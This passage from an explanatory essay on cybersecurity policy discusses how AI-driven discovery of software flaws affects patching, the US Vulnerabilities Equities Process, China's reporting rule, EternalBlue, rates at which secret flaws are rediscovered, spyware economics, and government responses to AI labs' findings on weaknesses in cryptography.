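where $N$ is the number of serious flaws that defenders find with the restricted model, $r$ is the share that an open-weight model could also find and exploit when it arrives, and $f$ is the share of affected computers that have the fix by then. Suppose, to invent some figures, that defenders find 1,000 flaws and the open model could exploit half of them. If 60% of computers have the fixes, the delay has done as much good as removing 300 flaws from every computer. If only 4% have them, the figure is 20.

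The last of these numbers probably differs most between products. By the end of August it was probably high for Firefox and low for the open-source projects with a backlog of reports from Anthropic. Fixes can also help attackers if makers publish them too early, as the Firefox experiment showed. Ament and colleagues advise makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

Researchers could measure $r$ by running GLM-5.3 without internet access on the April 2026 versions of programs that Glasswing's partners searched, and counting how many of the flaws found since then it can exploit. They would have to exclude flaws whose fixes might have been in its training data.

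Even this would not show how many flaws defenders would have fixed if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Researchers could get closer to an answer by running GLM-5.3 on the current versions of programs whose makers had early access, and on similar programs whose makers did not. If it finds far fewer exploitable flaws in the first group, the head start was worth having. If it finds about as many in both, Uren's conclusion holds for those programs, however long the delay lasted.

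## Government choices between keeping a flaw secret and having it fixed

Governments partly determine how much a head start helps defenders, because their intelligence agencies also find and buy flaws. An agency that learns of a flaw can tell the software's maker or keep it secret and use it for spying. If the agency keeps it secret, everyone who uses the software, including the people the agency is supposed to protect, stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

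### The American committee

American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or have it fixed. "Equities" are the interests each agency wants to protect. The Obama administration set up the process, and the White House published its charter in November 2017, which The Washington Times (2017) called the first public explanation of how the government decides. Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that demands for openness had grown after an anonymous group, the Shadow Brokers, leaked stolen NSA hacking tools.

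An agency that discovers an unpublished flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. If they disagree about what to do, the case goes to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Energy as well as the CIA and the Defense Department. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the maker should normally hear within seven working days. The board reconsiders every year any flaw it keeps secret.

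Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. They consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether owners would install a patch. They weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether the agency has another way to get the same information. They also consider the effect on American companies and on relations with allies.

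The charter excludes badly configured devices and products with no security features to break, so these never reach the board. Agreements with suppliers or foreign governments create a more important gap, because they can limit what officials may disclose. When the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone 5C in 2016, it said that it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit. An exploit broker can therefore keep a flaw out of the process by selling access and withholding the technical details.

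Few results are public. The government's first published figures showed that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten they had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not publish how many flaws they kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process is biased toward secrecy. There is some reason to think so, since the NSA runs the secretariat and is also one of the main users of secret flaws. But the NSA has no veto, and the ten reversals suggest that the yearly review sometimes changes the outcome.

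### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that learn of a flaw in their own software or network equipment to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The same rules forbid people to share details of an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

Officials are therefore likely to know about a flaw long before users can protect themselves. If a maker takes 100 days to produce a patch, about the median in the Zero Day Initiative's records, the ministry has the report about 98 days before the patch is ready.

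Independent finders are under pressure as well, although the 48-hour duty falls on makers. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a small component used in many programs, and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

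It is harder to show that Chinese intelligence uses the flaws that software makers report. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites research on China's national vulnerability database. The database published flaws before its American counterpart 43% of the time, but only 3% of the time when Chinese state hackers were exploiting the flaw. Its operators also later altered 267 publication dates. This is good evidence that officials delayed publication to help hackers, but the altered dates came to light in 2018, before the reporting rule existed. The rule gives the same officials more flaws to choose from.

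The American process covers flaws that the government already knows about, with a presumption that it should disclose them to makers. Under the Chinese rule, the government learns of flaws that makers already know about. Makers in China can still fix these flaws, but the rule gives the state a free supply of other people's discoveries.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue attacked a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and one compared gathering intelligence with it to "fishing with dynamite". They also said some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

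The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware began using it to spread between computers without anyone clicking anything, and within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals and clinics in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. In June, NotPetya, a destructive program that the United States and Britain attribute to the Russian military, spread partly through the same flaw. The White House estimated its damage at $10 billion. Flashpoint (2017) describes the publication of the VEP charter that November as part of the American response to such attacks.

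The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry appeared, so owners who had not installed it were partly to blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012 instead of 2017, owners would have had five years to install a patch rather than two months, and they would have replaced many of the vulnerable machines in that time anyway.

EternalBlue did this damage after thieves took it, without anyone having to rediscover the flaw. A government can also reveal a secret flaw by using it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had been using variants of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers leaked anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools from an attack the group had observed. A board that considers only whether a rival might find a flaw independently will underestimate the risk of keeping it secret.

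### Two estimates of rediscovery

Still, rediscovery is the part of the risk that researchers have tried to measure. The rediscovery rate is the share of secret vulnerabilities that someone else independently finds within a year. Two 2017 estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about three.

For RAND's study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart obtained a collection of secret flaws from exploit developers and checked which had since become public. In a typical year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of such a collection.

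*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimates that 15 to 20% of flaws are independently reported by a second person within a year. The estimate comes from duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The study had no access to flaws that anyone was keeping secret.

The estimates differ largely because each group could see different flaws. RAND's developers wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to avoid flaws that a common testing tool would find. Bounty hunters often use the same tools on the same popular products and race each other to report, which produces duplicates. RAND's figure is therefore probably more accurate for a government's best exploits, while the higher estimate is probably more accurate for ordinary flaws in popular software.

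Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. RAND could not count flaws that another government had found and kept secret, the kind of rediscovery that should worry the VEP board most. Duplicate reports mostly stop once the maker has fixed a flaw, so Herr and colleagues could not tell who would have found it later.

RAND's results are closer to theirs than the headline rates suggest. If 5.7% of flaws became public every year, a flaw would last about 17 years on average. RAND put the average life at 6.9 years, which would require a constant risk of about 14% a year. Either the risk changes as a flaw ages or the two calculations count different things, so both of RAND's numbers should be used with some caution in a simple formula.

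All this data predates AI models that can search code. Ellis calls RAND's work the cleanest available but thinks it almost certainly overstates how long a flaw would last in 2026. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the AI period. A good one would need another private collection of exploits, whose owners have little reason to share it.

In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a small database built into a huge number of apps, while Google's threat researchers separately concluded that attackers were preparing to exploit it. Ellis describes this as the first public case of an AI agent blocking an exploit before anyone used it. It shows that a defender's AI can find a flaw that attackers are keeping secret, but one case isn't enough to show how often that happens.

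### What the rate does to a stock of secrets

Suppose a government holds 100 secret flaws and other people find a share $r$ of the remaining ones each year. After $t$ years, the share still secret is

$$S(t) = (1-r)^t$$

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 7 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, close to RAND's estimate | 94 | 83 | 65 | 11 years |
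| 20%, the top of Herr and colleagues' range | 80 | 51 | 21 | 3 years |
| 60%, an assumption about AI | 40 | 6 | 0 | 9 months |

The 60% rate in the table is hypothetical. It shows what would happen if AI made rediscovery three times as common as the highest estimate from 2017. A spy agency can treat its stock of flaws almost as a permanent asset at a rate of 6%, but at 60% it would have to replace most of the stock every year and assume that, by the annual review, somebody else would probably have any flaw it kept.

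The formula leaves out theft and detection, which ended EternalBlue's secrecy. It also treats all flaws as equally easy to find, but the easy ones are found first, so those that remain are harder to find than average. Code changes can also accidentally remove a flaw that nobody had noticed.

AI may also break the formula's assumption that flaws disappear at a steady rate. A new model might find 30 of the 100 flaws in its first month and few afterwards. Attackers and defenders who use similar models are more likely to find the same flaws than two people with different habits. A rediscovered flaw may still go unfixed, because the finder may be another government that keeps it secret from the people who could repair it.

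### Cheaper exploits or shorter secrets

AI could help spyware firms by making exploits cheaper, which would also make it easier for new firms to enter the market. The Atlantic Council expects automation to let less skilled people operate the tools. In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. The flaw would have let them bypass two-factor authentication, the extra code or key that protects an account when somebody steals its password. The Atlantic Council also notes that vendors could lose customers, because states that can find flaws with AI may build their own tools. That loss of business would not help the spyware's victims.

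Newcomers may find the best-protected targets harder than this suggests. Ellis argues that at the top of the market, experts with AI do much better than AI alone. The evidence is a 2025 US government contest in which elite security teams had built all the leading automated systems. Models now need much less expert help than they did then, but a spyware firm still has to keep its exploits working through every update. Ellis thinks that for the hardest targets, this maintenance soon costs more than finding and developing the exploit did.

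AI could instead use up the stock of findable flaws. Software makers would search their own code with the same models and fix what they found, so the flaws that attackers kept secret would become useless within months. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies took this view in an open letter in August. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they wrote that AI already gives defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", though they also predicted more and more complicated attacks in the coming months. Companies that sell the models have an interest in this forecast, but Mozilla's experience with Firefox supports it for at least one product.

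A spyware firm would feel both effects at once. If an exploit chain costs $C$ to obtain and works for $L$ years, keeping access to a phone costs roughly

$$A = \frac{C}{L}$$

a year, before maintenance. Take an invented chain that costs $2 million and lasts four years, or $500,000 a year. If AI halves the cost but cuts the chain's life to six months, the firm pays $2 million a year, four times as much as before. If AI cuts the cost by 90% and the chain still lasts two years, it pays $100,000. So an exploit can get cheaper while access gets more expensive, and a broker's price for one exploit won't reveal which has happened.

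### How many flaws there are

How long a secret lasts depends on how many other flaws there are for people to find. If a program contains $N$ flaws that current methods can find, and defenders find $k$ of them a year more or less at random, the chance that they find a particular secret one is about

$$r \approx \frac{k}{N}$$

If there are 100 findable flaws and defenders find 40 a year, they have a 40% chance that year of finding the one a spy is keeping secret. If there are 10,000, the chance falls to 0.4%, and they could work for decades and still be unlikely to find it. Better AI helps defenders find more flaws each year, but it also increases the number of findable flaws, because it can detect some that no person would have noticed. New code adds more every day, and AI now writes a lot of that code.

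Even after a software maker finds a flaw, whoever holds the secret can keep using it until owners install a fix. Ellis concludes that AI has shortened the time it takes to find flaws but has barely changed the time it takes for fixes to reach users. A maker that learns of a flaw five days earlier may still need six weeks to get the patch to customers. Changing the programming language could do more. The Atlantic Council recommends memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent whole classes of mistakes, including the unchecked picture size described at the start. This reduces $N$ without anyone having to find the flaws one by one.

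Google's figures for 2026 fit the pessimistic forecast a little better so far. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws roughly doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers' use of zero-days also rose, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11, though it might have started to fall if the disclosures had been emptying their stock. But most of the growth in attacks came from flaws that were already public, and Google's researchers think that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and attackers were using it within four days of publication. A few months is also too short a time to see a stock run down, particularly if spies are using their secret flaws faster because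 they expect to lose them.

### Geer's proposal to buy everything

In a 2014 speech at the Black Hat security conference, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Dan Geer proposed that the United States openly buy the world's vulnerabilities, offering ten times any competing bid, and publish them all so that makers could fix them. Geer was then the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. His plan depends on flaws being scarce enough that each purchase noticeably reduces what rivals could use, including some of the flaws they already hold in secret. Geer thought they were. If flaws are plentiful, the government would spend heavily and its rivals would simply find others.

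Sellers could keep copies of an exploit or sell it twice, but this would hardly matter once users had the patch. The government might have been able to afford the purchases. If each of the 90 zero-days that Google counted in 2025 were worth $2 million to another bidder, a high estimate for anything but phone exploits, paying ten times as much would cost $1.8 billion a year. But a tenfold reward would attract many more sellers, and a dishonest programmer could plant flaws to sell them. The government would also have to give up its own best secrets, or at least stop outsiders from noticing which flaws it had declined to publish.

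AI weakens the case for paying such prices. A government that offered millions for each flaw in a backlog like Anthropic's would mostly be paying people to run a model. Money on the scale Geer had in mind would probably do more good if it went to maintainers for checking reports and writing fixes. Buying the few exploit chains that AI can't yet produce might still make sense, since rivals would find those hardest to replace.

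### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 the American government had to make a similar choice about AI companies' discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The public knew nothing about these discoveries for most of the autumn.

Anthropic had published its earlier results freely. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

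The later findings did affect systems in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

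On 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The officials did not name the affected methods. Soghoian, an independent security expert, complains that this left people to panic. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and thinks the civilian standards agency, NIST, should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

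Accounts of the pause differ. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses, promptly told the government, and restricted access to the findings. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not announce a pause, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had complied.

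The NSA may want more than a pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, lists rules the agency has shared with the companies. The rules would give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result, require security clearances for sensitive work, and limit what paying customers could discover. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

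A first look would be a little like China's 48-hour rule, because an agency that spies would hear about a weakness before most of the people who depend on the system. The VEP could in theory counterbalance this. Its charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of an unpublished vulnerability, which could include a report from an AI company, and Commerce and Treasury would have a say through its board. Nobody has said publicly whether the government used the process for these findings. The government did warn the public, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than the companies expected, so it did not simply keep the weaknesses for spying.

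The case for secrecy is stronger for a flaw in an encryption algorithm than for an ordinary software flaw. A patch can't fix weak mathematics, so the world has to move to different algorithms, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Publishing a working method now would help attackers for years. But a spy agency also gains more from secrecy, because it can record encrypted messages today and read them whenever it learns how, even after the senders have switched to a stronger algorithm.

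Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the argument for careful disclosure but not for a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that, and the joint statement endorses it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating, saying in a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when", though in June he had objected to its picking OpenAI's customers.

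The best argument for the pause is that nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist yet, but this works only if others are far behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A general lag that short makes a long American monopoly unlikely, though a Chinese laboratory wouldn't necessarily find the same weakness 90 days later. Meanwhile, the pause gives no new information to the people who need to know which systems to replace first. Limiting who sees the methods, while continuing the research and giving the owners of affected systems clear instructions, would keep most of the benefit of secrecy and do less harm.

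Anthropic and OpenAI could provide some of the missing evidence on rediscovery. If they found the same weaknesses within a few months of each other, officials should expect a foreign laboratory to find them soon as well. If they found different ones, there may be many more, and keeping any single weakness secret would protect less than it seems to. The companies did not say in their joint statement which happened, and they say they will not publish the exact dates of their discoveries.
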